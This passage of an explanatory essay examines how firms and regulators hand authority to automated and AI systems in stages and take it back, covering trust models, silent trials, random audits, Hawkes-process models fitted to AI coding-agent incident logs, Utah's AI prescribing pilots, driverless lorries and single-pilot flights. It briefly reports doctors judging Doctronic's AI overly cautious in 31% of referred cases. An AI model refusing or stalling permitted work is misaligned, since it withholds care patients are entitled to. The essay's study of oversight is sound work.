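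The operator's trust falls, and the operator goes back to opening any box that looks suspicious, including many that the machine would have left closed. When most of these turn out to be sound, the operator sees that the machine was right and starts to trust it again.

De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this hesitation never ends if cases that need action are rare enough. By their formula, that means fewer than about 40% of boxes in this example. If the machine is the worse one and more than about 60% of the boxes are damaged, most of its alarms are correct, and the operator may settle permanently on the false belief that it is the better machine.

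These results come from a mathematical model, not from observations of people at work. The supervisor in the model always makes the best choice for the case at hand and never opens a box just to learn something. Real supervisors sometimes open a box for that reason, but one with a full belt and a throughput target has little reason to.

### Silent trials and random checks

In a *silent trial*, the machine records what it would have done while people make the decisions without seeing its choices. In the model by de Véricourt and Gurkan, a supervisor who acts only on their own judgement and then compares the results with the machine's advice eventually learns how good the machine is. Gurkan similarly argues in ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023) that people should learn from machines "constantly, not just selectively".

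A silent trial can still miss errors that the operator and the machine both make. In the example, both would leave 615 of the 1,000 boxes closed, and about three of those would be damaged. To find these shared errors, the depot has to open some boxes at random, regardless of what the operator or the machine recommends. If it opened one box in ten, it would find a shared error only about once in every 3,300 boxes set aside. The random sample has to include cases in which the machine is confident, because checking only doubtful cases would miss its confident mistakes.

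A silent trial also doesn't show how people will react to the machine, because operators who never see its advice can't become dependent on it. A robot can't lift a crate silently, so the depot would have to test its grip in an empty cell. After the silent trial, the depot could choose parcels at random for the next step and handle the rest as before. If operators chose the parcels, they might give the machine the easy ones, which would make its error rate look lower than it really was.

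### Adjusting authority as beliefs change

A firm doesn't have to wait for a formal test to end before it changes how much it relies on a machine. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* treats authority as a weight, α, between 0 and 1:

decision = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × recommendation of an established method.

If the AI recommends 12 sorters for Saturday and the usual method gives eight, the depot schedules nine when α, the weight on the AI's recommendation, is 0.25. Routing choices can't be averaged this way because each parcel has to go to one cage. For routing, α could instead be the share of parcels that the machine routes.

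The firm uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the conditions it is working in. It then reduces α when a measure called Belief-at-Risk rises:

Belief-at-Risk = H × (1 + D) × C.

Belief-at-Risk is the product of H, the firm's uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1; D, a measure of how far its beliefs have just moved; and C, the expected loss. Suppose a depot has long thought there is a 10% chance that its labels have changed in a way that costs €100 an hour. Its Belief-at-Risk is 0.47 × 1 × 10, or 4.7. If new evidence raises the chance to 50%, Belief-at-Risk rises to 1 × 1.51 × 50, or about 76. The expected loss is five times as high, but Belief-at-Risk is 16 times as high because the depot has also become less certain and changed its mind quickly.

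If the depot becomes certain that the labels have changed, H falls to zero and so does Belief-at-Risk, even though the depot should then take back control. The model's separate penalty for operational risk would have to trigger that change.

In this model, an AI system can't gain authority just by reporting more confidence, which is useful if its confidence is poorly calibrated. In simulations, the adaptive policy scored higher than five simpler rules when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that quickly returned to the established method did better. The evidence comes only from these simulations and a replay of past financial markets, so it doesn't show how the policy would work with employees.

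### Taking control back after a cluster of errors

Three misrouted parcels in a month may be bad luck, but three in ten minutes probably have a common cause. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) bases its model on this difference, using a Hawkes process, in which each incident temporarily raises the expected rate of further incidents.

Suppose a machine normally has one incident every 100 hours. Each incident raises the expected rate by 0.1 incidents an hour, and this extra risk halves every five hours. Right after three incidents in quick succession, the expected rate is 0.31 an hour, or about one every three hours. After 20 hours without another incident, it falls to about one every 35 hours. A manager watching only the monthly average would hardly notice the cluster, but a supervisor using these figures would take over after the third incident and might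 hand back control the next day.

Yan and colleagues used real logs of AI coding agents to test whether past incidents help predict new ones. They fitted their model to some sessions and tried it on 78 others, which contained 52 incidents. It predicted the incidents better than a comparable model that ignored history. They found a similar improvement in a benchmark with 9,017 decisions, 270 of them failures. The analysis was exploratory, and coding agents may fail in different patterns from robot arms.

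All the results about when to take control are synthetic. Yan and colleagues trained a controller to manage a simulated project by choosing how carefully to check the work and how urgently to switch between human and AI control. It did better than leaving either the human or the AI in charge throughout. The controller kept people in charge for longer when incidents had a stronger tendency to cause more incidents. People were in charge 0.9% of the time when this tendency was at half its baseline strength, 46.4% at the baseline, and 73.6% at one and a half times the baseline.

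Labour costs mattered about as much. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25 times the baseline cut the share of time people were in control from 76.0% to 13.7%. The simulated project also had more incidents and ended with lower quality. A firm using such a controller would give people less control when wages rose, even if the machine had not become safer.

The model assumes that the supervisor sees incidents as they happen, but a depot may learn of a misrouted parcel only when the customer complains two days later, after the cluster of incidents has ended. The controller also sets only the probability of a switch at each moment, so it can't replace an emergency stop.

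### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah has written a staged handover into its agreements with companies whose AI prescribes medicines. Nolla Health's system, which began treating patients in October 2026, examines photographs of adults with mild to moderate acne and chooses among eight creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that doctors review the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out. For the next 400 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them weekly. After that, a doctor checks at least 10% each month.

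The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the conditions for moving to the next stage. The AI must agree with the doctors in at least 95% of cases, and it must not miss any "hard stop", such as a pregnancy, that requires it to refer the patient to a doctor. A severe adverse event sends every prescription back to human review. Utah has no veto step, which seems sensible because a doctor with time to veto a prescription also has time to approve it.

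These are small numbers of patients for testing such conditions. If doctors agree with 97 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could still be as low as 92%. If ten of the 100 patients have a hard stop and the AI catches all ten, it could still be missing up to 26% of such cases. The later monthly checks are also slow to find problems. At 200 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample covers 20, so in 82% of months it would miss an error that affects 1% of prescriptions. These limits are easier to accept for acne creams, because their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but the stages would be much too short for heart medicines.

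Nolla tested its system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* gives the company's figure of over 96% agreement with doctors in internal tests. Agreement can't show that the AI is better than the doctors, and a mistake they share counts as a success.

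An earlier pilot shows that whether an AI meets a threshold like Nolla's 95% can depend on how the firm counts approvals. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, and after seven months doctors were still reviewing every renewal. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the first reviewer agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended. When that doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the renewals. Doctronic would therefore meet Nolla's threshold only if the second doctor's approvals counted. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has begun an independent review.

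Doctronic's doctors thought the AI had been overly cautious in 31% of the cases it referred to them. One of the founders said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might help patients, but it would also change the software after the test and make harmful approvals more likely.

Utah has since tightened the rules. Doctronic could originally move to the next stage after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of little more than one for each of the 191 drugs on its list. It now needs 250 for each group of medicines. The state also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the list.

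Doctors had little say at first. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote a letter complaining that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and calling for an immediate suspension. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected that renewing a prescription can require judgement about new side effects or overdue laboratory tests. The state continued the pilot but set up a working group with the board. Nolla met the board before its own pilot began, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

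### A lorry cab and a cockpit

In spring 2025 the driverless lorry company Aurora began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat. Within weeks PACCAR, which made the lorries, asked it to put a person back because the vehicles contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed, but said that the observer wasn't needed for safety and wouldn't drive. It later planned to remove the observer by switching to lorries from another manufacturer, International.

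Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat because PACCAR was concerned about the vehicle, not because of a crash. Aurora's evidence was mainly about the driving software, so a good software record didn't resolve that concern. Changing the lorry also makes the record less informative, because the same software has to control different brakes and steering. The software still controlled the driving, so being in the seat didn't give the person authority over it.

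Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, stopped a handover proposed by aircraft makers, in which one pilot would rest during the cruise on long flights while the other stayed alone at the controls. A 2025 study for EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently show that this was as safe as having two pilots on duty. A pilot alone could fall ill or fall asleep unnoticed, and would have no one to catch mistakes. The resting pilot would also need time to wake up fully before helping.

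During the cruise, the autopilot already does most of the flying, and the second pilot's main job is to watch the first pilot. The autopilot's record is therefore little evidence of whether the second pilot is needed. A depot that wants to remove the second person from a robot cell should likewise find out everything that person does, including noticing when a colleague is hurt.

### Who gains from each step?

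In Utah, patients benefit most clearly. A year's subscription to Nolla costs about $60, less than half the price of even a cheap dermatologist visit, although some medicines cost another $50 a month. State officials hope to shorten waiting times, and Nolla's medical adviser argues that dermatologists will have more time for melanoma. Nolla gains most from the later steps, when it can treat more patients without paying doctors to read every prescription.

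Every prescription still carries a licensed doctor's name, but in the last step up to 90% of them may go out without a doctor reading them. A doctor could therefore be responsible for a decision they had no real opportunity to make. Utah requires companies to have malpractice insurance or insure themselves, which helps cover the cost of a claim but doesn't necessarily protect a doctor's reputation.

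Aurora saves a driver's wages only when the cab is empty. Airlines would save money by carrying fewer pilots on long flights, and the remaining pilots would spend hours alone in the cockpit. Pilots' unions opposed the idea on safety grounds, but their members' jobs were also at stake. Both concerns can be genuine, so a regulator has to judge the safety argument on its evidence instead of dismissing it as self-interest.

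Depot operators face the same conflict when they review the arm's decisions. If each step eliminates one job paying €35,000 a year, operators who report few errors help eliminate their own jobs, so they have a reason to object too often. A supplier or manager whose bonus depends on the savings has a reason to count too few errors, and paying operators a bonus when the machine moves up a step would give them the same reason.

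The depot could instead promise, before the trial starts, that nobody will lose their job or pay because of its result. It could later share the savings through higher wages or shorter hours for everyone at the site, not just the reviewers. With six operators, half of a €35,000 annual saving would be about €2,900 each. Someone who doesn't gain from the result should still decide whether the machine advances, as the doctor chosen by Utah's licensing board might. None of the three handovers guaranteed workers a share of the savings.
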